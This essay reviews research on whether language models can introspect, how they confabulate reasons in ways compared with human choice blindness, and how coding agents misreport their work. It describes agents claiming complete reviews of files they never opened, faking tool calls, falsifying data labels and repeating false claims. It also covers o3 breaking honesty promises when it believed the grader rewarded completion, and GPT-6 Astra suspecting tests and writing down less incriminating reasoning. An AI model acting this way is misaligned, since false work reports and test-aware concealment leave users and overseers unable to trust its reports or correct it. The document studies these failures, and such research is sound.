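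The visible conversation was identical in both versions, so the injection could not have changed the model's verdict if the model had judged only from the text. Two controls support the conclusion that it used something more. Injecting the matching word's pattern reduced the apologies more than injecting a random word's pattern did, and injecting the matching pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect. The model was therefore testing whether the word was its own by checking it against some trace of what it had been about to say.

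The same result shows how to fool the test. The model compares the word with its earlier internal state but has no independent evidence of how that state arose, so it accepts a forged word once researchers have planted a matching state. Ordinary users cannot inject concepts, but they can still fool the test with a word that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

This kind of check does not require memory between calls. When the same model reads the same transcript again, it recomputes practically the same internal activity, including its prediction of the next word. But this shows whether the model would have written a word, which is slightly different from whether it did. Models usually choose words with some randomness, so a model could fail to recognise an unlikely word that it produced. And if the software has switched to another model, the new one will check the old one's words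 against its own predictions.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model's denial is weak evidence that nothing happened inside it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, during the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from what it had stored while processing that exchange.

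By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. But when the researchers translated the activity of intermediate layers into the words it favoured, they found a strong "yes" signal that faded in the last few layers. The intermediate layers also held information about which of nine concepts had been injected. The best version of the test recovered 1.66 of the roughly 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify the concept perfectly. This version almost always identified "programming" but never "bread".

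The researchers then gave the model a text explaining how a network could have access to its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. The same text lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75 percent to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, so some of the effect may come from greater uncertainty in general.

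In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the missing reports in another open model, Gemma 3 27B. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many earlier features that each provide weak evidence of a disturbance and together suppress the gates. When they restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal gate works similarly, with a default answer that other signals switch off.

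The default "no" seems to come from training. Before being trained as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, false alarms nearly disappeared after a stage of training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones, so a "yes" became evidence of an injection.

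Other training may suppress true reports. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests. When they removed the activity pattern associated with refusal, detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. A small trained addition to the network raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. Developers could therefore make models report more of their existing internal states, but a model that readily says "yes" needs careful checking against trials without an injection.

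*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most negative results. Ferrara asked eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, whether an experimenter had altered their internal activity. Over more than 78,000 measurements, none did better than chance. A simple classifier that read the activity directly was right 75 percent of the time in one model and 95.8 percent in another, so the information was present. A model that Ferrara trained for the task was almost perfect.

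One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident after an alteration, so its confidence contained information that its answer did not. In the delayed word-pair test, confidence was no guide at all. Ferrara's models were smaller than the Gemma model that Macar and colleagues studied, and some of the alterations were not injected concepts, so the two sets of results are compatible. Together they show that an ability found in one model cannot be assumed in another.

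### Seen or thought?

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, applied concept injection to Johnson and Raye's problem. They tested six models that accept images as well as text. Each model received a picture and reported what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was.

Only Gemma 3 27B reliably named injected concepts. When given a plain grey image, it named the concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 35 percent of trials. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one only 3 times. When the researchers asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept about 3 percent of the time, so the injection was not simply making the model say the word.

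But Gemma often got the source wrong. In 23 percent of the same trials, it reported the concept as something visible in the grey image, and this rose to 51 percent when the injection was twice as strong. Johnson and Raye's theory would predict a similar error in people, since vivid imaginings have more of the detail that normally indicates perception. Putting a real object in the picture reduced correct reports of the thought from 35 to 3 percent. Asking about the injection before the picture reduced them to zero.

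Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, made the opposite mistake. With no thought injected, it still reported one for 150 of 151 images, and often named something it associated with the object, such as "happy" for a dog.

The confusion also affected ordinary descriptions. The researchers injected the visual pattern of an absent object where Gemma processes the image, then, without mentioning thoughts, asked for a caption. The object appeared in 87 percent of the captions, but when asked directly whether it was in the picture, the model answered "yes" in at most 19 percent of cases. As with Dora's rats, the content had a real source inside the system, and the error was in identifying that source.

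### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Some critics think these models only detect that something is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise an argument by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, who found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a matched change to the text they were reading. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, also writing in 2026, found that models can notice a disturbance and then make up what it was about.

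In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They injected a concept at one of ten marked places in a text, or nowhere, and asked three small models to name the place or answer "none". On average, the models found the right place in 44 to 66 percent of trials, while guessing among the ten places would succeed in 10 percent. The researchers had chosen the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so scores would probably be lower for typical concepts. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, also wrongly named a place in more than a third of the trials without an injection.

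The researchers traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group influences whether the model reports any change, and the other helps select the place. When they redirected the second group to a different place, the model most often named that place instead. The reports therefore depend on identifiable internal processes.

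Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, question how much such a success means. They altered the processing of one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The finished base model was right 89.6 percent of the time. But in an untrained network with random weights, a simple classifier could find the altered sentence 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The disturbance leaves a trace in any network of this design.

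The model still has to be trained to report the trace. Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time while the model was still guessing. Rubin and colleagues do not show that the model relies on the same trace as their classifier, and they do not rule out introspection. They object to inferring from a model's ability to find a disturbed sentence that it can, for example, explain its reasoning faithfully.

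Both sides accept that internal changes can alter some models' reports while the text stays the same, and that these reports are unreliable and sensitive to wording. They disagree about whether noticing a disturbance counts as introspection. Studies also differ on how closely detecting a disturbance is tied to naming it. Macar and colleagues found largely separate mechanisms for the two. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main model, prompts that improved one also tended to improve the other, but this did not hold in two larger models.

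None of these detection rates measures how reliable a model's everyday statements about itself are. In every injection experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the state themselves. When a model says that it is fairly sure of an answer, or that it deleted a file because the file looked like a duplicate, there is no planted state to check the statement against. The decision to delete a file may also have causes in many parts of the network at once, unlike a single injected pattern for "bread".

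## Reasons given after the fact

Suppose an agent deletes a file and the user immediately asks why. The request, the command and all the agent's written reasoning are still in its context, but its answer can be wrong anyway. People with healthy memories also give false reasons for choices they made seconds earlier, so a complete record would not by itself make a model's explanations true.

### Stockings and detergent

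In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

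In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, eight of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. Learning "ocean" with "moon", for example, should make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. These pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. They almost never gave a word pair as a reason, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

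Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, without observing their own thinking. If so, people who didn't make the choice should give the same explanations. In one study, 152 students read an extract from a novel, some of them without one or two descriptive passages. Leaving the passages out made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. But students who had read the passages said they increased it, and students who had read the shortened version predicted almost exactly the same effects.

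According to the theory, people can also give true reports when the real cause happens to be the obvious one. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Slightly less than a third eventually credited his hint. Some participants had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

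Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not show how often everyday explanations are false. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are also wrong about what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper may know that one pair seemed better to her without knowing what made it seem better.

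The strongest evidence that people often do know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed in nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot, and then stated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. In the standard model of such decisions, the value of an option is

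V = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is the option's score on an attribute and each *w* is the weight that the person gives it. (The researchers also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute.) The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

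Morris and colleagues then paid other people to work out the weights from the same choices. These observers did worse, with average correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the original participants probably knew something that the observers could not learn from the choices alone. However, the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the questionnaire listed every attribute. The stocking shoppers had no such help, and few people would think to list "position on the table" as an attribute. People seem to know much more about the considerations they weighed than about influences they never considered.

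The comparison with observers would also work for models. If a second model reads only the transcript and explains a choice as well as the model that made it does, the original model's explanation is not evidence of introspection.

### The shovel and the chicken coop

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. Asked to point to related pictures, the patient chose a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and a shovel with his left hand.

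Only the left hemisphere could speak, and it had not seen the snow. When the experimenter asked about the choices, the patient said, "Oh, that's simple," and explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that he could have said "I don't know". The part of his brain that answered had never received the reason for the shovel, so he had not forgotten it. A model that takes over a conversation from another model, without the first one's reasoning, is in much the same position.

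Later work has complicated the classic picture of two isolated hemispheres. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in their field of view, and can answer in speech or with either hand. But a patient can know that something appeared on the left without knowing that it was a snow scene. If the speaking hemisphere had known about the snow, it could easily have given the true explanation for the shovel. The experiment cannot show how often people with intact brains also explain their choices without knowing the real reason.

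### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to show that healthy people can give reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

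In 354 switched trials, participants noticed the switch at once only 46 times (13 percent). Including the switches they reported afterwards, they detected at most 26 percent. They defended the rejected faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the faces they had chosen. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave their reason for the original choice, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Nisbett and Wilson could show only that position influenced shoppers as a group, whereas here the researchers could identify individual false reasons.

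*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found similar results with jam and tea. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Forgetting the original choice does not seem to be enough to explain the effect, according to another study, *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

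But some of these people may have noticed and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran a computer version with colour photographs, with eight switches for each of 41 people. Participants reported 56 percent of the switches at the time and, after the researchers revealed the trick, correctly identified 83 percent of the rest. Their pupils had widened at switched pictures whether or not they spoke up. Of the ten people who never mentioned a switch during the task, nine said they had thought it was part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen.

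This objection is serious, because someone who knowingly justifies the wrong picture is pretending, not confabulating. It is weaker for faces. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the test with black-and-white portraits, participants later identified only 29 percent of the switches they had not reported. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in such experiments can come to prefer the option they had rejected, which would not be explained just by their staying silent about a switch they noticed. The original 13 percent therefore probably exaggerates how blind people are to their own choices, but some of the false reasons still look sincere.

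### What models leave out of their reasons

Anthropic's 2025 tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku examined how the model adds 36 and 59. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recounts that the model combined features that calculate with features that act like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When Anthropic's researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

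A transcript could not have corrected the model's explanation, because the lookup took place inside the network and left no text. The model gave the explanation most people would give for a sum, much as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. Barez and colleagues class such explanations as incomplete rather than false. That seems generous, since a user who wanted to know how the model reached 95 would learn the wrong procedure.

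Written reasoning can also omit a cause that appears in the prompt. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a line stating that the answer is C, and checking whether it changes the model's answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 tests that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Anthropic found one such omission by tracing a model's internal computation. A trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4, and the last step was to multiply a cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it.

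These percentages depend heavily on how faithfulness is judged. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested several families of reasoning models, rated 69.7 percent of their reasoning as faithful with one automatic classifier and 82.6 percent with another. The two results differed most for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. The study also found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user.

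A model's answer may even be determined before it starts to reason. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained a simple classifier to predict the final answers of five small models from their internal activity just before the first word of reasoning. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored at least 0.988 for every model on questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles. Reasoning also helped most with the puzzles, where it raised one model's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to show how a model reached its answer when the model could not have reached it without reasoning.

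When Cox and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer, they sometimes made up facts to support it. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

### The haiku about quarks

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, changed what models took their task to be. The experiment used six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and eight unusual subjects for a haiku. Ou first recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to write about quarks, and kept only the part specific to that subject. The model then received a different prompt, typically a request for a haiku about a cellphone. Ou added the quark pattern to the model's activity while it processed the end of this prompt, then let it write without further interference. This is a form of concept injection in which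 the injected pattern represents a task rather than just a word.

The models behaved as though the user had asked about quarks. When Ou made them repeat the request word for word, they gave the injected subject in 47 of 48 combinations of model and subject. Four of the models produced finished haikus that Ou could score, and 95 of those 96 were about the injected subject. The models' reasoning did not mention the subject the user had requested.

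Ou then added warnings to the prompt. The table shows the topics of these four models' haikus, as percentages of 96 haikus for each kind of warning.

| Warning in the prompt | Injected subject only | Both subjects | Requested subject only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Something is off" | 80 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Re-read the request | 77 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| The requested subject by name | 92 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

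A warning that named the right subject worked no better than a vague one. In the smallest Qwen-based model, 29 percent of the reasoning produced after a warning included an invented action by the user, such as correcting an earlier request or typing the wrong word. This share was 8 percent after the vague warning and 46 percent after the explicit one. In the remaining cases, the reasoning stuck to the injected subject. Misreading a warning is hard to distinguish from inventing a story, though, and a human and an AI judge agreed on only 21 of the 24 cases that both assessed.

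When Ou typed the false subject into the prompt as an ordinary request and kept the explicit warning, the same model switched to the subject in the warning for six of eight pairs. The injection therefore overrode a correction that usually overrode a written request.

Ou compares this behaviour to choice blindness, and the two have a good deal in common.

| | Switched faces | Injected request |
|---|---|---|
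| What the researcher changes | The picture a person receives after choosing | The model's internal activity before it answers |
| Where the truth remains | In the person's memory of the last few seconds | In the prompt, which the model can still read |
| Detection without a warning | At most 26 percent in the original study | No sign of it |
| What the false account appeals to | Features of the rejected face | A mistake or change of mind by the user |
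| Hidden trace of the truth | Wider pupils in later experiments | Two to three times the usual attention to the requested subject |

Warnings help less than hoped in both cases. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that warned participants noticed switches sooner but not more often. Even so, people in that study eventually detected 61 percent of the switches, whereas Ou's models almost never returned to the requested subject alone.

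The main difference is that Johansson and colleagues changed the picture the person saw, while Ou changed the model itself and kept the prompt the same. The forced answer "bread" in Lindsey's prefill experiment is closer to the card trick. Ou's models also acted on their false belief, so they resemble Schnider's retired psychiatrist, who left therapy to see her patients, more than someone who only explains a choice of photograph.

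An ordinary user could not cause this failure, because the injection requires access to the network's internal activity. The effect was also weak in a model not trained to reason. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detects an injected concept, and Ou leaves open whether a model with that ability would notice an altered request.

### Was the true reason available?

Whether an explanation of a choice is true or false does not by itself show whether the speaker had access to the real cause. A speaker has access if the real cause can shape the report independently of general knowledge about what usually causes such choices.

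| | With access to the true reason | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation | A person choosing a home correctly says that size mattered most | A model in a new session guesses correctly why it deleted a file |
| False explanation | A participant notices the switched photograph but defends it anyway | The split-brain patient explains the shovel by the chicken coop |

On current evidence, the arithmetic case resembles the shovel case. The cases in which models included hints in their reasoning but omitted them from their answers are closer to that of the participant who noticed the switch, because the information was available but did not reach the user. A test that counts only false explanations would not distinguish these two failures.

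Information can also be in the context without being accessible in this sense. Ou's models attended to the requested subject more than usual, but when Ou blocked that attention in two of them, they still wrote the same haikus about the injected subject. Without an injection, blocking that attention made them lose the requested subject altogether.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates the two questions with a game in which a model is supposed to have made a secret choice. If the context stated the choice, the model later assigned it a probability of about 99.9 percent. When the researchers picked an option by random sampling and put it in the conversation, the model gave reasons for whichever option had come up. But when they supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model reported that reason, so it could give a true reason when one was available.

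Chance may be the best answer to some questions about a model's motives. If an agent is equally likely to pick either of two methods and sampling determines which it picks, any argument it later gives for its choice is a rationalisation, even if the argument is good.

The two kinds of false explanation also need different remedies. If a model has the true reason but leaves it out, a developer may be able to train it to be more forthcoming, or find the reason in its written reasoning. If the model has no access to the reason, asking again will not help, and someone has to test the suspected cause without relying on the model's explanation. For the deleted file, an investigator could restore the folder and run the agent 20 times with the user's remark about running out of disk space in the request and 20 times without it. If the agent deletes the file 18 times with the remark and twice without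 it, the remark was very probably a cause, whatever the agent says about duplicates.

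## False reports made with the record in view

When an agent finishes a task, it normally sends its user a work report saying what it did. Its tool calls and their results are usually still in its context then. If the report is false even though that record is available, missing memory can't be the reason. An amnesic patient who says "I went to work" has no memory of yesterday to consult, but an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened could check its own transcript.

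Such a claim is an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own log shows it did not do. The definition does not specify intent, so an overclaim may be a sincere error, a habit learned in training or a lie.

### Claims to have read every file

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaims with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. They gave agents five reviewing jobs: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, a decision on whether a payments program was ready for release, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers applied no pressure in the prompts and asked the agents to state the scope of their review.

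The test for whether an agent had opened a file was lenient. Software searched the tool results for lines that occur in only one file, and it counted a file as "touched" if even one such line appeared, including in keyword search results. By this standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of runs. An AI judge then compared the description of scope in each incomplete review with the list of files touched.

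| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a review misleading if it hides the gap or denies it. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80.4 percent) met this definition. The share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

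A user who reads "I reviewed every file" doesn't know whether the review was complete, and needs to know how often such claims are true. Even if all 366 complete reviews included one, the share of true claims would be only

366 ÷ (366 + 409) = 366 ÷ 775 ≈ 47 percent

The real share must be lower, because some agents that touched every file never reported doing so. "Complete" is also a loose label, since in 17.8 percent of the complete runs the agent had read less than half of the lines.

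In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 program files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". It missed a planted error in one of the 46 files it skipped. Some misleading reports contained no false sentence. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them.

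False claims of completeness often hid failures. Agents that made these claims missed 58 percent of the planted errors, compared with 32 percent for agents that had touched every file.

The eight proprietary models probably didn't lose the record. For four of the five jobs, the files filled at most 27 percent of the smallest context among these models, and the proofs filled 76 percent. Smyth and colleagues can't rule out an effect of context limits on the four open-weight models. Some main agents might have passed on false claims from helper agents whose logs they couldn't see, but helpers can't explain all the false reports. Opus 5, the three GPT-5.6 models and Gemini never used helpers in the main test, and they falsely claimed that 164 of their 320 incomplete reviews, or 51 percent, were complete.

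The researchers designed the jobs to demand thoroughness, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their percentages therefore don't apply to agents' work in general.

### Work reports from real coding sessions

Two other studies looked at ordinary work. Both used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share, so the studies are not fully independent of each other.

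Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared a sample of 435 work reports with the session records. They found that 162 reports (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a claim that the records contradicted or did not fully support. This category is broader than overclaims because it includes unsupported claims that may be true.

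Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of mistakes agents make using a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Agents sometimes admit to mistakes they did not make, so the researchers also checked each claim against the records. They left out another 56 claims because the records were not enough to settle them.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
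| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after the agent sent the work to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A count of 14 to-do items when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one component for silent audio without a test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Crediting a fix to a set of changes merged over an hour before the fix existed |

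(Some claims belong to more than one category.)

Most of these agents had done real work and then claimed more than it supported. One tested a plugin on its own, using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung the next time it was started. Perfect recall of the test would not have prevented this mistake, because the agent drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

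Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken, or when, whereas false claims about actions were common in OverclaimBench. This may be because this set includes only problems that users noticed, and a plugin that hangs is much easier to notice than a file the agent never read.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

The other study, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), compared what agents said they would do, what they did and what they reported. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. Much of the omission is ordinary summarising, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Leaving actions out doesn't make a report false, but its reader learns little about how the agent worked.

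The researchers also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They calculated LCS, the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order.

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

drift = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

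Suppose an agent plans to read the code, change it and run the tests. It reads the code, changes it, then does both again without running the tests. It has carried out two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. It then reports that it changed the code and ran the tests. Both steps are in the plan but only the change is in the log, so drift is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In the sessions where agents diverged most, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the actual work.

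Part of that correlation comes from the formulas. Drift can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the log contains every planned step in order, anything a report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that agents misreport their work to match their intentions.

One step of the study failed validation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI model to help decide whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67 percent of these claims, while the human check accepted only 36 percent. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the resulting estimate that 35.3 percent of claims were unsupported. Yang and colleagues' similar figure of 37.24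 percent is a share of reports, not claims. The measure of drift did not depend on the failed step.

The hand check also found a report that said "All tests pass" when the agent's commands had only searched the test files. An agent that reports a planned test as a completed one resembles a patient who reports his old routine as yesterday's events, but the agent has both the plan and the log of what it did in its context. Its mistake is therefore closer to the failure to reject a wrong memory that Moscovitch's theory describes than to amnesia. It may also have a more ordinary cause, such as using the plan as an outline for the summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their data do not show intent.

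### Poor checking

An agent may overclaim because it never compares its report with the log. The log records what the agent did, so it has no entry for a file the agent skipped. To find skipped files, the agent has to compare the full list of files with the list of those it opened.

Agents sometimes fail to check even the text they are reading. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, the agents that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form in their reports. They also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The agents seem to have described the proof they expected.

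*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) provides experimental evidence that misreading can cause false reports. Agents given misleadingly worded tool results overclaimed in 62 to 100 percent of their answers, depending on the kind of claim. With clear wording, the rate fell to 8 percent for claims about scope, 0 percent for completeness and 20 percent for uncertainty. An agent determined to deceive would have had no reason to stop when the wording improved. But even when the tool correctly labelled a document's identification number, agents reported it as a scan's in 94 percent of answers.

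In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Simple miscounting does not explain this well. If agents were just overlooking a few files, those that had read almost nothing should rarely make the claim.

### Rewarded overclaiming

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to sound successful. If a grader sees only the final report, a false claim of a complete review can score as high as a true one and takes less work. An honest admission that the review is incomplete may score lower. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 percent of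 their incomplete reviews.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models adjust their honesty to what they believe a grader wants. They took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents stating either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, or the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

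| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it if the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, so training can produce such a dependence. But the experiment concerned broken promises in unreleased versions of one model, not ordinary work reports.

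False reports can also persist when they aren't rewarded. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 separate times to combine four numbers to reach a target number. The model had already learned to report its failures, but the reward now depended only on whether its answer was right. The 20 versions solved 34 to 49 percent of the problems, but they reported anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures. The average was 63 percent, compared with 68 percent before this training.

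So the training left it to chance whether the model admitted a failure, rather than consistently teaching it to hide failures. Even tiny rounding differences in the calculations could change the outcome. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made admissions more frequent, but adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent. Some models that stay silent about a failure may therefore lack a learned cue to report it, though Feng and colleagues could not tell whether a silent model had recognised its error.

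### Lying

A false statement made with the evidence against it in view is a lie only if the model represents the statement as false and makes it in order to mislead. Rewarded overclaiming is defined by its origin in training. Training could produce a model that never checks its claims, one that checks them and lies, or one that has learned to end every review by claiming it is complete. Of these, only a model that fails to register that its claim is false is confabulating.

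Some models have falsified evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. It is hard to see how an agent could fake a record by sincerely misremembering it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test, by Apollo Research, in which models did a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. In response to follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. But Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo does not treat the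 model's low falsification rate as strong evidence of good behaviour.

These cases show that some models can deceive, but not that deception is the likely cause of every false claim that a review is complete.

### What would distinguish an error from a lie

The clearest evidence of a lie would be written reasoning in which the model states its intention to mislead, but the absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model did not lie. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue real-world goals with their own computers. Several Claude agents were promoting a tool that tells people which benefits they can claim. The charity Heifer International turned it down, but one agent told the others that Heifer had also "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and this claim in its stored notes, which were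 part of every prompt. It then wrote emails saying that Heifer was using the tool around the world.

Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the Claude agents' reasoning. Opus 4.1 may have held two contradictory claims without comparing them, or its reasoning may have left out what shaped the emails. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information.

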